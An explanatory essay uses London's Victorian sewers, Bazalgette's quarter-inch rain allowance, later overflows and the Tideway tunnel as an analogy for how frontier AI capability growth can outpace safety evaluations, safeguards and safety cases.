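# London's Overloaded Sewers as a Model for AI Safety Margins That Newer Systems Outgrow

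## What is a design basis, and how can growth defeat it?

A design basis is the load or event that engineers specify in advance and then build a system to withstand. Bridges, dams, power stations and drains all have one. For London's Victorian sewers, the engineer Joseph Bazalgette chose a set flow of sewage plus a quarter of an inch of rain (about 6.4 mm) per day. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a stricter definition for nuclear plants. Its 2022 glossary defines the design basis as the range of conditions and events that designers take "explicitly into account", under established criteria, so that the plant can withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. "Explicitly" means that someone has to write the figure down, and the assurance covers nothing outside it.

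AI developers also choose safety measures for systems of a certain capability. Their systems have quickly become more capable, so London's outgrown sewers are a tempting comparison.

### Load, capacity and margin in a car park

The terms are easier to learn from a multi-storey car park. For years, British designers assumed that the heaviest vehicle would weigh 2,500 kg, according to CarExpert's *Older car parks could collapse under electric vehicle weight*. *Enhancing the Whole Life Structural Performance of Multi-Storey Car Parks* (Henderson, Johnson and Wood, 2002) gives the matching spread load as 2.5 kilonewtons per square metre (kN/m²), or roughly 255 kg per square metre. This assumed load is the design basis. The load is what the floor has to carry on a given day. The capacity is the largest load it can carry while still doing its job, and the margin is the room between the two, expressed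 as the ratio of capacity to load. An exceedance is a load greater than the design basis.

Suppose an engineer gives the floor a capacity of 5 kN/m², twice its design basis of 2.5 kN/m². When parked cars load it to 2 kN/m², the margin, which is the ratio of capacity to load, is 2.5. If heavier cars raise the load to 2.5 kN/m², the margin falls to 2. At 3 kN/m² the load exceeds the design basis, but the floor still stands, with a margin of about 1.7. The reserve runs out only at 5 kN/m², when the margin reaches 1.

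The doubling in this example is a safety factor, which people easily confuse with the design basis. The design basis is a claim about the world, in this case how heavy the cars will be. The safety factor is a multiplier that engineers add because that claim or their own calculations may be wrong. *Safe Design*, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006), dates numerical safety factors to about the time of Bazalgette's sewers. It traces the term back at least to a mechanics manual of 1858 and reports that in the 1860s a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. Hansson uses "safety margin" only for a reserve measured as a difference, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft. The car park example uses a ratio because that is more convenient for a load that grows by percentages.

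Lead time is the time from deciding to add capacity to having it in use. *Car park design needs to evolve* (Institution of Structural Engineers, 2023) reports that the average vehicle weighed 1.5 tonnes in 1974 and almost 2 tonnes in 2023, which is growth of about 0.6% a year. If the load grows at a yearly rate *g*, a margin *m* lasts ln(*m*) / ln(1 + *g*) years. A margin of 2 would therefore last well over a century at the pace of car weights, and an owner who needs two years to strengthen the floors has no reason to hurry. If the load doubled every year, the same margin would last one year, and strengthening that began on the first day would still finish a year late. The size of a margin is therefore of little use to an owner who doesn't also know the growth rate and the lead time.

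### Return periods, and what lies beyond the design basis

Rain has no obvious maximum, so designers of drains and flood walls choose how rare a storm the structure must handle. A storm at least as large as the 1-in-30-year storm has a 1 in 30 chance of occurring in any given year. Thirty years is called its return period, which misleads people into expecting thirty quiet years between such storms. The chance of no such storm in one year is 29/30, and the chance of none in thirty years is (29/30)³⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one in thirty years is about 64%.

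The same formula, 1 − (1 − 1/*T*)ⁿ, gives the chance of at least one occurrence in *n* years of any event with a return period of *T* years, provided its yearly chance stays constant. In the US Geological Survey's explainer *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a house on the edge of the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage. Real floods are as irregular as the formula implies. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years.

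The designers therefore accepted some risk of exceedance when they picked the figure, so an exceedance need not mean that they made a mistake. In the 1960s, the US government chose the 100-year flood as the basis for its flood insurance programme because it seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. A stricter or looser standard could also have been reasonable.

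The formula assumes that the yearly chance of a flood stays constant. The USGS lists new paving, new reservoirs and shifts in climate among the things that can make a 100-year flood more common. If a growing town paves enough ground to turn its 1-in-30-year flood into a 1-in-15-year flood, the chance of at least one such flood in thirty years rises from 64% to 87%, even if its pipes stay the same. Even without growth, the size of a 100-year flood is uncertain. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the 90% range runs from 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet of water per second.

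Nuclear engineers call an accident outside the chosen figure a beyond-design-basis accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Beyond design-basis accidents* defines it as one that could happen but that designers did not fully provide for because they judged it too unlikely. Analysts still study such accidents to learn how much a plant can withstand. *Strategies for Nuclear Structures under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events* (Liu, 2025) gives design-basis accidents an expected frequency between once in 100 and once in 100,000 years per reactor, and classes rarer ones as beyond design basis.

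Nuclear designers also plan for some severe events beyond the design basis, which the IAEA calls "design extension conditions". These events are too rare for full protection but too serious to leave out of the design, so designers assess them with best-estimate calculations instead of the deliberately pessimistic ones they use for the design basis.

### Three ways a margin disappears

The first way growth can defeat a design basis is by increasing the load. Cars are a mild example. Some now exceed 3 tonnes fully laden (LocalGov, 2023), which puts them above the old 2,500 kg design vehicle. In 2024, Hurwitz, Fisher and Schneeman checked whether heavier cars endanger the floors of American car parks. They calculated the load with electric cars of 5,858 lb (about 2,660 kg) in every bay and fully laden ones of 6,908 lb in both lanes of the aisle. In all the common types of structure, the load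 stayed within the American design load of 40 lb per square foot (about 1.9 kN/m²). Earlier work that they cite found slightly higher loads on short spans and in densely packed garages, so the result does not show that every building is safe. Hurwitz and colleagues could do this calculation only because their firm had monitored the load by tabulating vehicle sizes since 1983.

A margin can also disappear under a constant load, because the capacity decays. Henderson and colleagues reviewed more than 200 case studies of car parks and found that salt was a common cause of damage. Vehicles can carry in de-icing salt from roads 20 miles away. The salt soaks into the concrete along the wheel tracks and, on a typical unsurfaced deck, starts to corrode the upper steel bars after about 25 years. Much of the damage is hidden, and counting the cars would not reveal it.

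The figure can also be wrong from the start. British engineers once designed flat concrete slabs using rules from a code published in 1957. The code-writers later withdrew those rules because the provisions on shear (the force that can push a column through a slab) were inadequate under certain conditions. Floors designed this way could have less capacity than intended from the day they opened. At Fukushima, the error was in the assumed load. The plant's designers had planned for a tsunami lower than the one that struck in 2011.

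Errors of this kind may be the hardest to catch. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that failures in modern aircraft trace back to safety requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard, and that no accident has come from a failure to check the finished system against those requirements.

These causes also combine. In 1997 a 120-tonne section of the top floor of Wolverhampton's Pipers Row car park, built in 1965, collapsed. The slab had failed around one column, and the failure spread to eight others. Investigators blamed a series of small oversights in design, construction, inspection and maintenance, the trade magazine Building reported.

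A safety factor is meant to absorb such accumulations. Hansson lists what engineers expect it to cover: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. For any one mode of failure, though, all of these draw on the same reserve. The part that heavier cars have used up can no longer cover corrosion or a mistaken formula.

### Frontier AI and its safety measures

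*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced systems of the day. A model at the frontier one year may therefore be well behind it the next.

Such a system is built around a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text, then train the model further on tasks where they can reward good results. More computation lets them train a larger network on more examples and for longer. The prediction error falls fairly regularly as computation increases, and broader ability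 tends to follow, because good predictions about computer code or chemistry depend on capturing how they work. It is much harder to foresee which skills will appear at which scale.

Better algorithms get the same result from less computation. Effective compute is a rough measure that combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, so ten times the computation with algorithms twice as efficient counts as a twentyfold increase. Capability can also rise after training, when developers find better ways to instruct a model or connect it to software tools.

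A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and developers often use one to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as give real help with a biological weapon. An evaluation is saturated when models score so high that it no longer measures differences between them or rules anything out. One measure that is harder to saturate is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

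Safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security that keeps thieves from copying the model, prevent or limit harm from a model. Developers link tests to safeguards in a safety framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds and the stronger protection required once a model crosses them. The framework covers all of a company's frontier models.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that one system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a publicly available model. They argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because tests show that its dangerous abilities fall below red lines set by experts. That argument stops working for more capable models, and the developer would have to argue instead that the safeguards hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

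Their sketch contains something close to a design basis. It allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and for a limited amount of further training. Beyond those allowances, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The numbers are only illustrative. Safety cases have critics in older industries too, who object that a poor one gives false assurance and a good one is very hard to write or review.

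### The comparison and its two questions

London's engineers sized a sewer system for a stated load, and the city outgrew it. AI developers have written tests, set thresholds and built safeguards for the models they knew, and models have since become more capable. In this comparison, a model's capability corresponds to the rain and sewage, and the strength of a safety measure to the size of the pipe.

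Engineers can mostly track the safety margin of a car park, because they can weigh cars and calculate or test the strength of a floor. To track the margin of a safeguard as AI capability grows, a developer would need to measure capability, measure how much of it the safeguard can handle, and find a way to put the two on the same scale.

Another question is whether the idea of a design basis transfers to AI at all. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades on the safety of critical systems, use the nuclear term in discussing AI but also explain why the engineering behind it is hard to reproduce. Engineers lack detailed knowledge of how a trained model works, so they struggle to specify and verify its behaviour. The developer of a general-purpose model also doesn't know where customers will use it, which leaves much of the hazard analysis to whoever builds the final application. Nuclear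 engineers fix their design basis during hazard analysis, when they already know what kind of plant they are building and where it will stand.

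## How much rain were London's sewers designed to carry?

Bazalgette designed London's sewers to carry a quarter of an inch of rain in 24 hours, which is about 6.4 mm a day, or a quarter of a millimetre an hour. He gave this figure, which he also expressed as a hundredth of an inch per hour, in *On the Main Drainage of London*, a paper he read to the Institution of Civil Engineers in March 1865. Many popular accounts wrongly give the capacity as 6.5 mm per hour, about 24 times too high. The Engineer's *Sewage solution*, an article about the city's new relief tunnel, gives 6 mm per hour.

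The sewers were designed for a quarter of a millimetre of rain an hour, which is light drizzle. A shower of 2 mm in one hour is about eight times that rate and, even allowing for the water that soaks away, might have caused an overflow in 1865. The Engineer may therefore overstate how much capacity the system has lost when it contrasts a supposed design rate of 6 mm an hour, which is heavy rain, with overflows that now follow as little as 2 mm of rain.

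### Sewers that catch other sewers

Until about 1815, Londoners could be punished for putting sewage into the sewers, which were meant for rainwater. In 1847 Parliament required houses to drain into them, and within about six years the authorities had abolished thirty thousand cesspools. The old drains had become combined sewers, which carry household sewage and rainwater in one pipe. They emptied into the Thames in the middle of the city, mostly around low tide, and the rising water carried the sewage back upstream.

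The remedy was a set of large intercepting sewers, laid across the old sewers and slightly below them to catch their flow before it reached the river. The new sewers carried it east to outfalls at Barking Creek and Crossness, well downstream of London Bridge. As much as possible flowed there by gravity, and steam engines lifted the rest.

The interceptors had to carry sewage, because the purpose of the scheme was to keep it out of the river in London. Rain did the river no harm, and Bazalgette thought it even did some good, but in a combined sewer it mixes with sewage. He therefore had to decide how much of the mixture the interceptors should carry away before the rest overflowed into the river.

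### Checking the quarter of an inch

The volumes he reported make it possible to check the rain figure. In millions of cubic feet a day, they were:

| | Sewage flowing in 1865 | Sewage provided for | Rain provided for |
|---|---|---|---|
| North of the Thames | 10 | 11½ | 28½ |
| South of the Thames | 4 | 5¾ | 17¼ |
| Total | 14 | 17¼ | 45¾ |

The provision for sewage and rain together comes to 63 million cubic feet a day, or about 1.8 billion litres.

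North of the river, the interceptors served four districts of 10, 17½, 11 and 14½ square miles, 53 in all. A quarter of an inch of water over one square mile is about 581,000 cubic feet, so over 53 square miles it is about 31 million, close to the 28½ million in the table. Rain at a quarter of an inch per *hour* would bring about 740 million cubic feet in a day, nearly twelve times what the whole system could carry.

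The small shortfall probably comes from the suburbs. Halliday (1997), in *Sir Joseph Bazalgette and the Main Drainage of London*, a doctoral thesis on the scheme, reports that the plan allowed a quarter of an inch of rain a day in built-up areas but only an eighth in the suburbs, where more of the rain soaks into soft ground or runs into streams. Halliday also gives a larger northern drainage area, about 68 square miles. Over that area, the 28½ million cubic feet averages 0.18 of an inch, between the two allowances.

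The planned pumping capacity is also consistent with the daily figure of a quarter of an inch of rain. Steam engines at Abbey Mills in east London were to lift the flow from the two lowest northern districts, which covered 25½ square miles. Bazalgette estimated that they would have to lift at most 15,000 cubic feet a minute of sewage and rain combined. A quarter of an inch of rain a day over that area would use a little over two-thirds of this capacity, leaving the rest for sewage. A quarter of an inch an hour would require lifting nearly 250,000 cubic feet a minute for the rain alone.

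### How much sewage

Bazalgette estimated the volume of sewage from the population. He planned for 30,000 people per square mile, the average for a fully built-over district, or 20,000 in outlying districts. Where a district already held more than 30,000 per square mile, he used its actual population. He assumed each person would produce 5 cubic feet of sewage a day, or 31¼ gallons (about 142 litres). Sewage volume closely follows the water supply, and in 1856 different parts of London received between 20 and 25 gallons per person a day, so he was allowing for 25% to 56% more than people then used.

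The flow also varied through the day. One of Bazalgette's assistants, a Mr Lovick, measured it and found that sewage from the fashionable West End peaked two or three hours later than sewage from the East End. Bazalgette added a further allowance to the measurements and assumed that half the day's sewage would arrive within six hours, which is twice the average rate. A square mile with 30,000 people, producing 150,000 cubic feet of sewage a day, would average 6,250 cubic feet an hour but need sewers that could carry 12,500 at the peak.

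Bazalgette designed the whole system for 17¼ million cubic feet of sewage a day, enough for 3.45 million people at 5 cubic feet each. (The Engineer rounds the population up to four million.) The flow in 1865 was already 14 million cubic feet, so the allowance for sewage was about 1.23 times the actual flow overall and only 1.15 times north of the river, in a city that was still growing. Sewage could exceed this allowance without bursting the sewers, but the excess would take up room that Bazalgette had meant for rain.

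### From 155 wet days to 12

Bazalgette had several years of his own rainfall measurements. Rain fell on about 155 days a year, but it reached a quarter of an inch on only about 25 of them.

Much of the rain never reached the sewers. At the end of 1857, Joseph Bazalgette and two other engineers, George Parker Bidder and Thomas Hawksley, compared rainfall with the flow in the sewers. The flow was always much smaller, and some noticeable falls of rain added nothing that they could detect. The rest of the water had evaporated, soaked into the ground, or reached the sewers long after the rain had stopped.

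The interceptors also had spare room for most of the day. By his reckoning, a hundredth of an inch of rain an hour would take up about as much room as the peak flow of sewage. A sewer built to hold both would be half full of sewage during the six busiest hours. The other half of the day's sewage is spread over the remaining eighteen hours, so it flows at a third of the peak rate and leaves room for about two-thirds more rain, or roughly a sixtieth of an inch an hour.

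Allowing for the losses and the spare room, he thought rain would probably overfill the sewers on no more than 12 days a year, and then only briefly. That is a low standard compared with modern drainage design, which plans for 1-in-30-year storms.

The estimate of 12 days is the weakest step in the design. It is based on daily rainfall totals, but a sewer has to cope with the rate at which water arrives. If a quarter of an inch falls in two hours, the rate is an eighth of an inch an hour, more than twelve times what the interceptors could take. Long sewers spread out a short burst and the ground absorbs some of the rain, but Bazalgette doesn't show how he got from daily totals to hourly flows. Halliday (2019), in lecture slides, compares the expected 12 overflows a year with the 60 or so that London had by then. The city's growth explains some of the difference, but the original estimate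 may also have been too low.

### Weirs as safety-valves

Bazalgette knew that almost every year violent storms dropped an inch of rain in an hour, and sometimes two inches, which is 100 to 200 times the design rate. An inch of rain over the 53 square miles north of the river is about 123 million cubic feet. Even if half of it soaked away, the water left from that one hour would be about as much as all the interceptors on both sides of the Thames could carry in a day.

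He judged it neither wise nor practicable to build interceptors large enough for that. But even in a rare storm the water needed an outlet, or it would flood the property it fell on. So he built overflow weirs, "to act as safety-valves", at the junctions between the interceptors and the main valley sewers. A weir is a low wall that holds the flow back up to a certain height. In dry weather and light rain, everything goes down the interceptor. Once the interceptor is full, the surplus spills over the wall and runs to the Thames by the old route. He argued that by then the rain would have diluted the sewage a great deal.

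One of these overflows, at Old Ford in east London, was a brick chamber about 150 feet long, where two of the northern interceptors met. In heavy rain the surplus poured over five weirs into channels leading to the River Lea. Large iron gates in the chamber controlled about three-quarters of the northern sewage. If an interceptor failed, the staff could divert that share into the Lea within a few minutes.

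Overflows to the river were therefore part of the original design, and the first one did not mean that London had outgrown it. They also made exceeding the sewers' capacity much less dangerous than overloading a car park, where a floor can collapse. When an interceptor is overloaded, it spills, and the harm depends on how much it spills, how often, and how dirty the water is.

Some of Bazalgette's contemporaries wanted separate sewers for rain and sewage, so that no storm could push sewage into the river. Bazalgette called the idea "most impracticable". Every house would need a second set of drains and every street a second sewer, which he estimated would cost £10 million to £12 million. The main drainage works he built cost about £4.1 million. He also thought that the interference with private property would be intolerable on its own. He did not argue that separate sewers would fail to protect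 the river.

### An argument that the weather settled

Three referees challenged the quarter-inch allowance before construction of the approved scheme began. Sir Benjamin Hall, the minister whose approval the plan needed, had sent it to them for review, and they reported in July 1857. According to Halliday, they wanted to provide for two-fifths of an inch of rain a day throughout the area, and for 7 cubic feet of sewage a head instead of 5. They also wanted to drain a larger area. Their system would have handled 211 million cubic feet a day, compared with 69 million in the version of Bazalgette's plan that they reviewed. They estimated that it would cost more than £5.4 million, while estimates for his plans ranged from about £2.1 million to £2.4 million. Part of the difference came from their outfalls, which were many miles further downstream.

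The referees warned that Bazalgette's provision for storm water did not go far enough "to prevent the frequent pollution of the river". The two sides disagreed less than the tone of the dispute suggests. Both expected overflows, but they differed over how much rain was worth paying to intercept, which they could not settle with a formula.

Bazalgette, Bidder and Hawksley replied on behalf of the Metropolitan Board of Works, the body responsible for London's drainage, and the exchange turned bitter. In the hot, dry summer of 1858, the stench of the Thames drove members of Parliament out of their library. Within weeks the government introduced a bill that gave the Board borrowing powers and freed it from the minister's veto, and the Board went ahead with its own scheme. Halliday concludes that the weather decided the matter, not the merits of the two cases. The sewers were built to a figure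 that one engineer had chosen for good reasons, but it was adopted because Parliament badly wanted the work to start.

### Could the storm sewers explain the error?

Some of the new sewers could take heavy storms, and the hourly figure might conceivably apply to them. The northern High Level Sewer replaced two open watercourses, the Fleet and Hackney Brook sewers. Bazalgette made it large enough for "the largest and most sudden falls of rain" along most of its route, and in places it measured 9½ feet by 12. South of the river, the High Level Sewer and its branch could carry all the floodwater from about 20 square miles of higher ground, which kept it away from the crowded, low-lying streets near the Thames. The storm water flowed into a creek at Deptford, and only the sewage and a limited amount of rain continued to the outfall, through four iron pipes, each 3½ feet across.

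He called these "drainage sewers" and calculated their sizes with a different formula from the one he used for interceptors. London's 1,300 miles of sewers, most of them older and smaller, fed into 82 miles of main intercepting sewers. The limit of a quarter of an inch a day applied to how much rain the interceptors could divert from the river, not to how much could run off a street without flooding it.

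The storm sewers don't explain the error very well, though. The largest storms brought one or two inches an hour, so a sewer built for them would need to take far more than a quarter of an inch an hour, even after losses to the ground. Bazalgette also doesn't give a quarter of an inch an hour as the capacity of any sewer. The popular figure of 6.5 mm an hour looks like his quarter of an inch a day, loosely converted to millimetres, with "day" changed to "hour". Somebody probably misread the unit and others copied the mistake. The storm sewers may have helped the mistake survive, since 6.5 mm an hour sounds reasonable for a tunnel ten feet high.

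### Did Bazalgette double the pipes?

Another popular story also overstates the interceptors' capacity. The Institution of Civil Engineers' web page *London sewer system* says that Bazalgette calculated the pipe diameter needed for the capital's densest population, with the most generous allowance of sewage per person, and then doubled it, remarking, "We're only going to do this once and there's always the unforeseen". The page adds that with the smaller pipes, the sewers would have overflowed in the 1960s. It cites no source for this, although the same institution published his 1865 paper. The Museum of London's *How Bazalgette built London's first super sewer* has a milder version, in which he insists on large tunnels instead of narrow pipes and doubles their proposed size to allow for the city's growth.

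Bazalgette described a different method. He assumed the population density of an average district when fully built over, and used higher figures only where more people already lived. He then used standard hydraulic formulas to calculate the size of each interceptor from its slope and the quantities of sewage and rain it had to carry. He did not mention doubling the results, and his remark that much larger interceptors would have been unwise suggests that he hadn't.

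A sewer can also be too large, because a small flow in a wide channel runs slowly and drops its solids. Bazalgette took care to keep the flow in his sewers fast enough to clean them. Halliday notes that Bazalgette criticised the brick sewers of Paris as too large to carry away deposits.

The southern outfall sewer's capacity almost exactly matches its planned load, with no hidden reserve. The sewer is a circular pipe 11½ feet across that falls 2 feet per mile. Eytelwein's formula, one of those Bazalgette used, gives the speed of the water in feet per second as about 93√(*rs*), where *s* is the slope and *r* is the area of the flow divided by the length of wall it touches. For a full circular pipe, *r* is a quarter of the diameter, so the water moves at a little over 3 feet per second and the sewer can carry about 28 million cubic feet a day. The planned load was 17¼ million of rain plus sewage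 at twice its average rate of 5¾ million, or 28¾ million in all.

The story implies a large difference in capacity, because a pipe half as wide carries less than a fifth as much water. It has a quarter of the area, and the water runs more slowly on the same slope. At half its diameter, the southern outfall could have carried about 5 million cubic feet a day. The planned sewage alone would have run at more than twice that rate during the busiest hours of a dry day. This is only one sewer, but all the intercepted sewage south of the river had to pass through it.

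Bazalgette may still have said something of the kind in conversation. Halliday found that he left very few personal papers, so it would be hard to rule out. The story could also have grown out of his design. The rain allowance was about as large as the peak flow of sewage, so an interceptor had roughly twice the capacity that sewage alone would have needed. He intended the extra capacity for rain, so it would already be in use on a wet day.

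## How did London outgrow its sewers, and what did the repair take?

London outgrew Bazalgette's allowance for sewage within about sixteen years of his 1865 paper. He had provided for 3.45 million people, and the 1881 census counted about 3.8 million in the area the Metropolitan Board of Works drained. The Board had finished the main works only six years earlier.

The extra sewage took up room that Bazalgette had meant for rain. If he sized the whole system as he sized the southern outfall, for the full rain allowance of 45¾ million cubic feet a day plus sewage at twice its average rate, it could carry about 80 million cubic feet a day. By 1901 the county of London had about 4.5 million people. At 5 cubic feet per person per day, doubled for the busiest hours, their sewage would have taken up 45 million of that capacity, leaving about 35 million for rain. The rain allowance would have shrunk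 from a quarter of an inch to less than a fifth of an inch. With eight million people, sewage alone would have filled the interceptors in the busiest hours of a dry day.

The county's census understates the load, because the sewers also served newly connected districts outside the area Bazalgette had planned for. In December 1899 the London County Council, which had replaced the Board in 1889, approved in principle a scheme to enlarge the main drainage. This was eighteen years after the census showed that the population had passed his figure. Storm relief works followed in 1904.

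A storm relief sewer protects streets and basements by carrying surplus storm water, and some sewage with it, to the river by a shorter route. London could therefore spend heavily on its sewers and flood less often without making the Thames any cleaner.

Some of the early trouble had little to do with growth. Bazalgette's scheme moved the sewage downstream without treating it, so larger sewers would only have delivered more untreated sewage to the same place. In 1878 the paddle steamer *Princess Alice* sank near the outfalls after a collision, and more than 600 people died. Gresham College's *London's Ecology* reports a common rumour that fumes from the polluted water had overcome many of them. The authorities then built large ponds at Barking to settle out the solids, boats dumped the sludge in the outer estuary until 1998, and fish returned to the river.

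### Nine million people and harder ground

London grew quickly again after the First World War. Greater London's population reached about 8.6 million in 1939, fell below 7 million by the early 1980s, and is now about nine million. In a 2025 statement on the website of the construction firm Costain, the head of Thames Water, which now runs the sewers, said a system built for four million people serves more than nine million. That comparison overstates how much the load on Bazalgette's own sewers has grown, because many outer suburbs have separate pipes for rain and sewage, and some drain to other treatment works.

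Bazalgette's estimate of water use per person has held up much better than his population estimate. He allowed for 142 litres a day, and the average person in a British home now uses roughly 140.

London's ground also absorbed less rain as more of it was paved. A lawn can soak up the first few millimetres of a shower, while a paved drive sends most of the rain to the drain within minutes. Around the turn of this century, Londoners were paving over nearly 3 square kilometres a year, twice the area of Hyde Park.

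Before the recent repairs, the sewers overflowed about 60 times a year, sometimes after only 2 mm of rain. In a typical year they released about 39 million cubic metres into the tidal Thames, according to the *Legacy Report 2025* from Tideway, the company that built London's new relief tunnel. That volume equals about 22 days of the combined flow of sewage and rain that Bazalgette designed his interceptors to carry.

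Bazalgette had expected rain to overfill the sewers on no more than 12 days a year. The rise from 12 to 60 is a poor measure of how far the system deteriorated, because his figure was a forecast of days, while the modern one is a count of spills in a system with 57 outlets. A cloudburst over Hammersmith can open an outlet there while the interceptors elsewhere still have room, and a wet weekend may count as one spill or several, depending on the rule for separating spills. A fair comparison would require a count from the 1870s made under the modern rule.

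### Why the overflows became so frequent

Population growth added sewage to London's pipes every day, and new paving added runoff when it rained. The runoff did more harm when sewage already filled much of the pipe, so it would be misleading to give each cause a fixed percentage of the blame.

London's sewers overflow after as little as 2 mm of rain. That much rain is ordinary in London and would cause spills in any plausible climate, so heavier storms can't explain the weekly overflows. Storms matter much more for street flooding.

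Weak investment kept capacity down. The County Council made changes to Bazalgette's system, but Thames Water's *EDM Annual Return Guide 2025* (2026) calls the company's current plans the most significant upgrade to its wastewater network in 150 years. This implies that neither the company nor its predecessors had done anything on that scale since Bazalgette.

The treatment works were a bottleneck too. When a storm sends a works more flow than it can treat, the excess goes into the river, however large the sewers are. Thames Water enlarged five works, raising capacity by 60% at Beckton, north of the river, and by 44% at Crossness, south of it. Thames Water's *Annual Performance Report 2025/26* (2026) says these upgrades prevent 40 million tonnes of discharges a year. A cubic metre of sewage weighs about a tonne, so this is roughly as much as all the overflows released in a typical year.

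A 1991 EU directive on urban waste water changed what counted as failure for London's sewers. It required adequate sewers and treatment by the end of 2000. It tolerated overflows in exceptional rain, but London's sewers were spilling in moderate rain. In October 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the United Kingdom had broken the directive, both in the sewers draining to Beckton and Crossness and in those at Whitburn in north-east England. Governments could argue that compliance would cost too much, but the court rejected that defence for London because the British government had already decided to build a tunnel.

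When the directive's deadline passed, London's sewers had the same capacity and carried about as much as they had the day before. But overflows that had been a nuisance now breached the directive.

### The floods of July 2021

In July 2021 the drains also failed to prevent homes from flooding. On 12 July heavy rain fell on west London for just over two hours, and on 25 July a similar storm covered a larger area for around four hours. The London Flood Review's *Summary for policy-makers* (2022) records reports of flooding at more than 1,500 properties. Thames Water commissioned the review from an independent group of experts, who used the company's own computer model of the sewers.

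In the storms of July 2021, large areas received more than 50 mm of rain, and the worst-hit place more than 90 mm. Bazalgette already knew of storms that dropped about 50 mm in an hour, but the 2021 storms were rare because so much rain fell over so wide an area. Rainfall exceeded the 1-in-30-year level over 69 square kilometres on 12 July and 123 on 25 July. At its peak, the first storm passed the 1-in-200-year level over 9 square kilometres.

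Thames Water now generally designs new flood protection schemes for a 1-in-30-year storm, but older sewers don't have to meet that standard. The experts found that some areas can no longer cope with a 1-in-5-year storm. The chance of at least one such storm in ten years is 89%, compared with 29% for a 1-in-30-year storm. But the experts concluded that the rain that caused the 2021 floods would have overwhelmed even a system built for a 1-in-30-year storm.

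Both storms came at or around high tide. The overflows drain to the Thames by gravity, so they work only while the water in the sewer is higher than the river. When the tide rises above an outlet, a flap shuts to keep the river out of the sewer, and storm water builds up behind it unless pumps can lift it out. The overflows Bazalgette built as safety-valves can therefore close during the storms he built them for. High tide contributed to the flooding in 8 of the 15 districts the experts analysed.

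The experts changed one condition at a time in the model to separate the causes of the flooding. The storm's track and the tide level made the most difference. Blockages, groundwater leaking into the pipes and how staff ran two large pumping stations made little difference to the overall extent of the flooding. London had too little capacity for those storms even when its equipment worked.

In Kensington and Chelsea, the sewers overfilled, lifting manhole covers and pouring water into the street. In Waltham Forest, the streets flooded because the street drains could not take in water fast enough. Some of the sewers below apparently had room to spare, so an engineer who measured only the sewers there could have concluded that the system had a healthy margin.

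Local repairs had mixed results. At Westbourne Grove, a new storage tank lowered the water in the main sewer by 400 mm, but four properties it was meant to protect still flooded. Around Formosa Street in Maida Vale, a scheme diverted water away from places that had flooded before, as its designers intended, but raised the water level in other sewers. Some of the properties that flooded for the first time in July 2021 probably drain to those sewers.

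### A new tunnel with its own design basis

The largest repair, the Thames Tideway Tunnel, protects the river and is the last stage of a programme described in the Environment Agency's *Liquid history* (2021). Thames Water finished extending its treatment works in 2013, then built the Lee Tunnel, which opened in 2016 and catches spills from London's largest overflow, at Abbey Mills. The Tideway tunnel runs 25 km from Acton in the west to Abbey Mills, where it joins the Lee Tunnel, and deals with 34 of the most polluting overflows.

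When an interceptor is full, the surplus now drops down a shaft into the tunnel instead of pouring into the Thames. It flows east and stays underground until the Beckton works can treat it. If the tunnel fills up, the surplus spills into the river as before. The tunnel also needs time to empty between storms, because water left over from one storm takes up room needed for the next.

Bazalgette designed his sewers to handle a certain rate of rain, whereas the new tunnel is designed to limit how much sewage reaches the river in a typical year of rain. Tideway expects the new tunnel and the Lee Tunnel together to prevent about 95% of the 39 million cubic metres that used to spill in such a year, which leaves about 2 million. Planners expected that once the tunnel opened, the remaining spills would fall on at most four days a year, a third of the number Bazalgette was prepared to accept.

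The two tunnels can hold 1.6 million cubic metres, according to The Independent. Before the repairs, the sewers spilled 39 million cubic metres a year in 60 overflows, an average of 650,000 cubic metres each, so the tunnels could hold about two and a half average overflows. But the safety margin depends on larger storms, because a system allowed to spill on four days a year has to contain the fifth-largest storm of the year. If the designers had sized the system for exactly that standard, it would have no spare capacity in that storm, and any growth in the load would soon add a fifth day of spills.

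The allowance for growth is thus much less certain than the allowance for rain. Thames Water presents the programme as a response to both population growth and climate change, but the four-day limit applies only to conditions at the tunnel's opening. The structure is designed to last at least 120 years (Tideway, 2026), but the load could outgrow it much sooner. If Londoners went on paving 3 square kilometres a year, after ten years a 10 mm storm could send up to 300,000 cubic metres of extra water into the drains, nearly a fifth of what the tunnels can hold. The true figure would be lower because some of the paving would be in suburbs with separate rain pipes.

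The study that led to the tunnel also considered reducing the load by laying separate pipes for rain and catching rain in soil and ponds before it reached a drain. It concluded that only a scheme to store, screen or treat the overflow before it reached the river would fully meet its aims for the Thames. Opponents called the tunnel a nineteenth-century answer and argued that roads and roofs should drain elsewhere. The flood experts later recommended combining planted drainage with larger pipes and tanks, which suggests the choice was less stark than either side made it sound.

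### Twenty-four years

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Study of the overflows begins |
| 2005 | Study published |
| 2007 | Government backs a tunnel |
| 2010–2012 | Two rounds of public consultation |
| 2015 | Ofwat, the water regulator, licenses Tideway |
| 2016 | Construction begins |
| September 2024 | First sewage flows into the tunnel |
| February 2025 | Last of 21 connections |
| August 2026 | Thames Water takes over operation |
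| February–August 2028 | Expected final acceptance |

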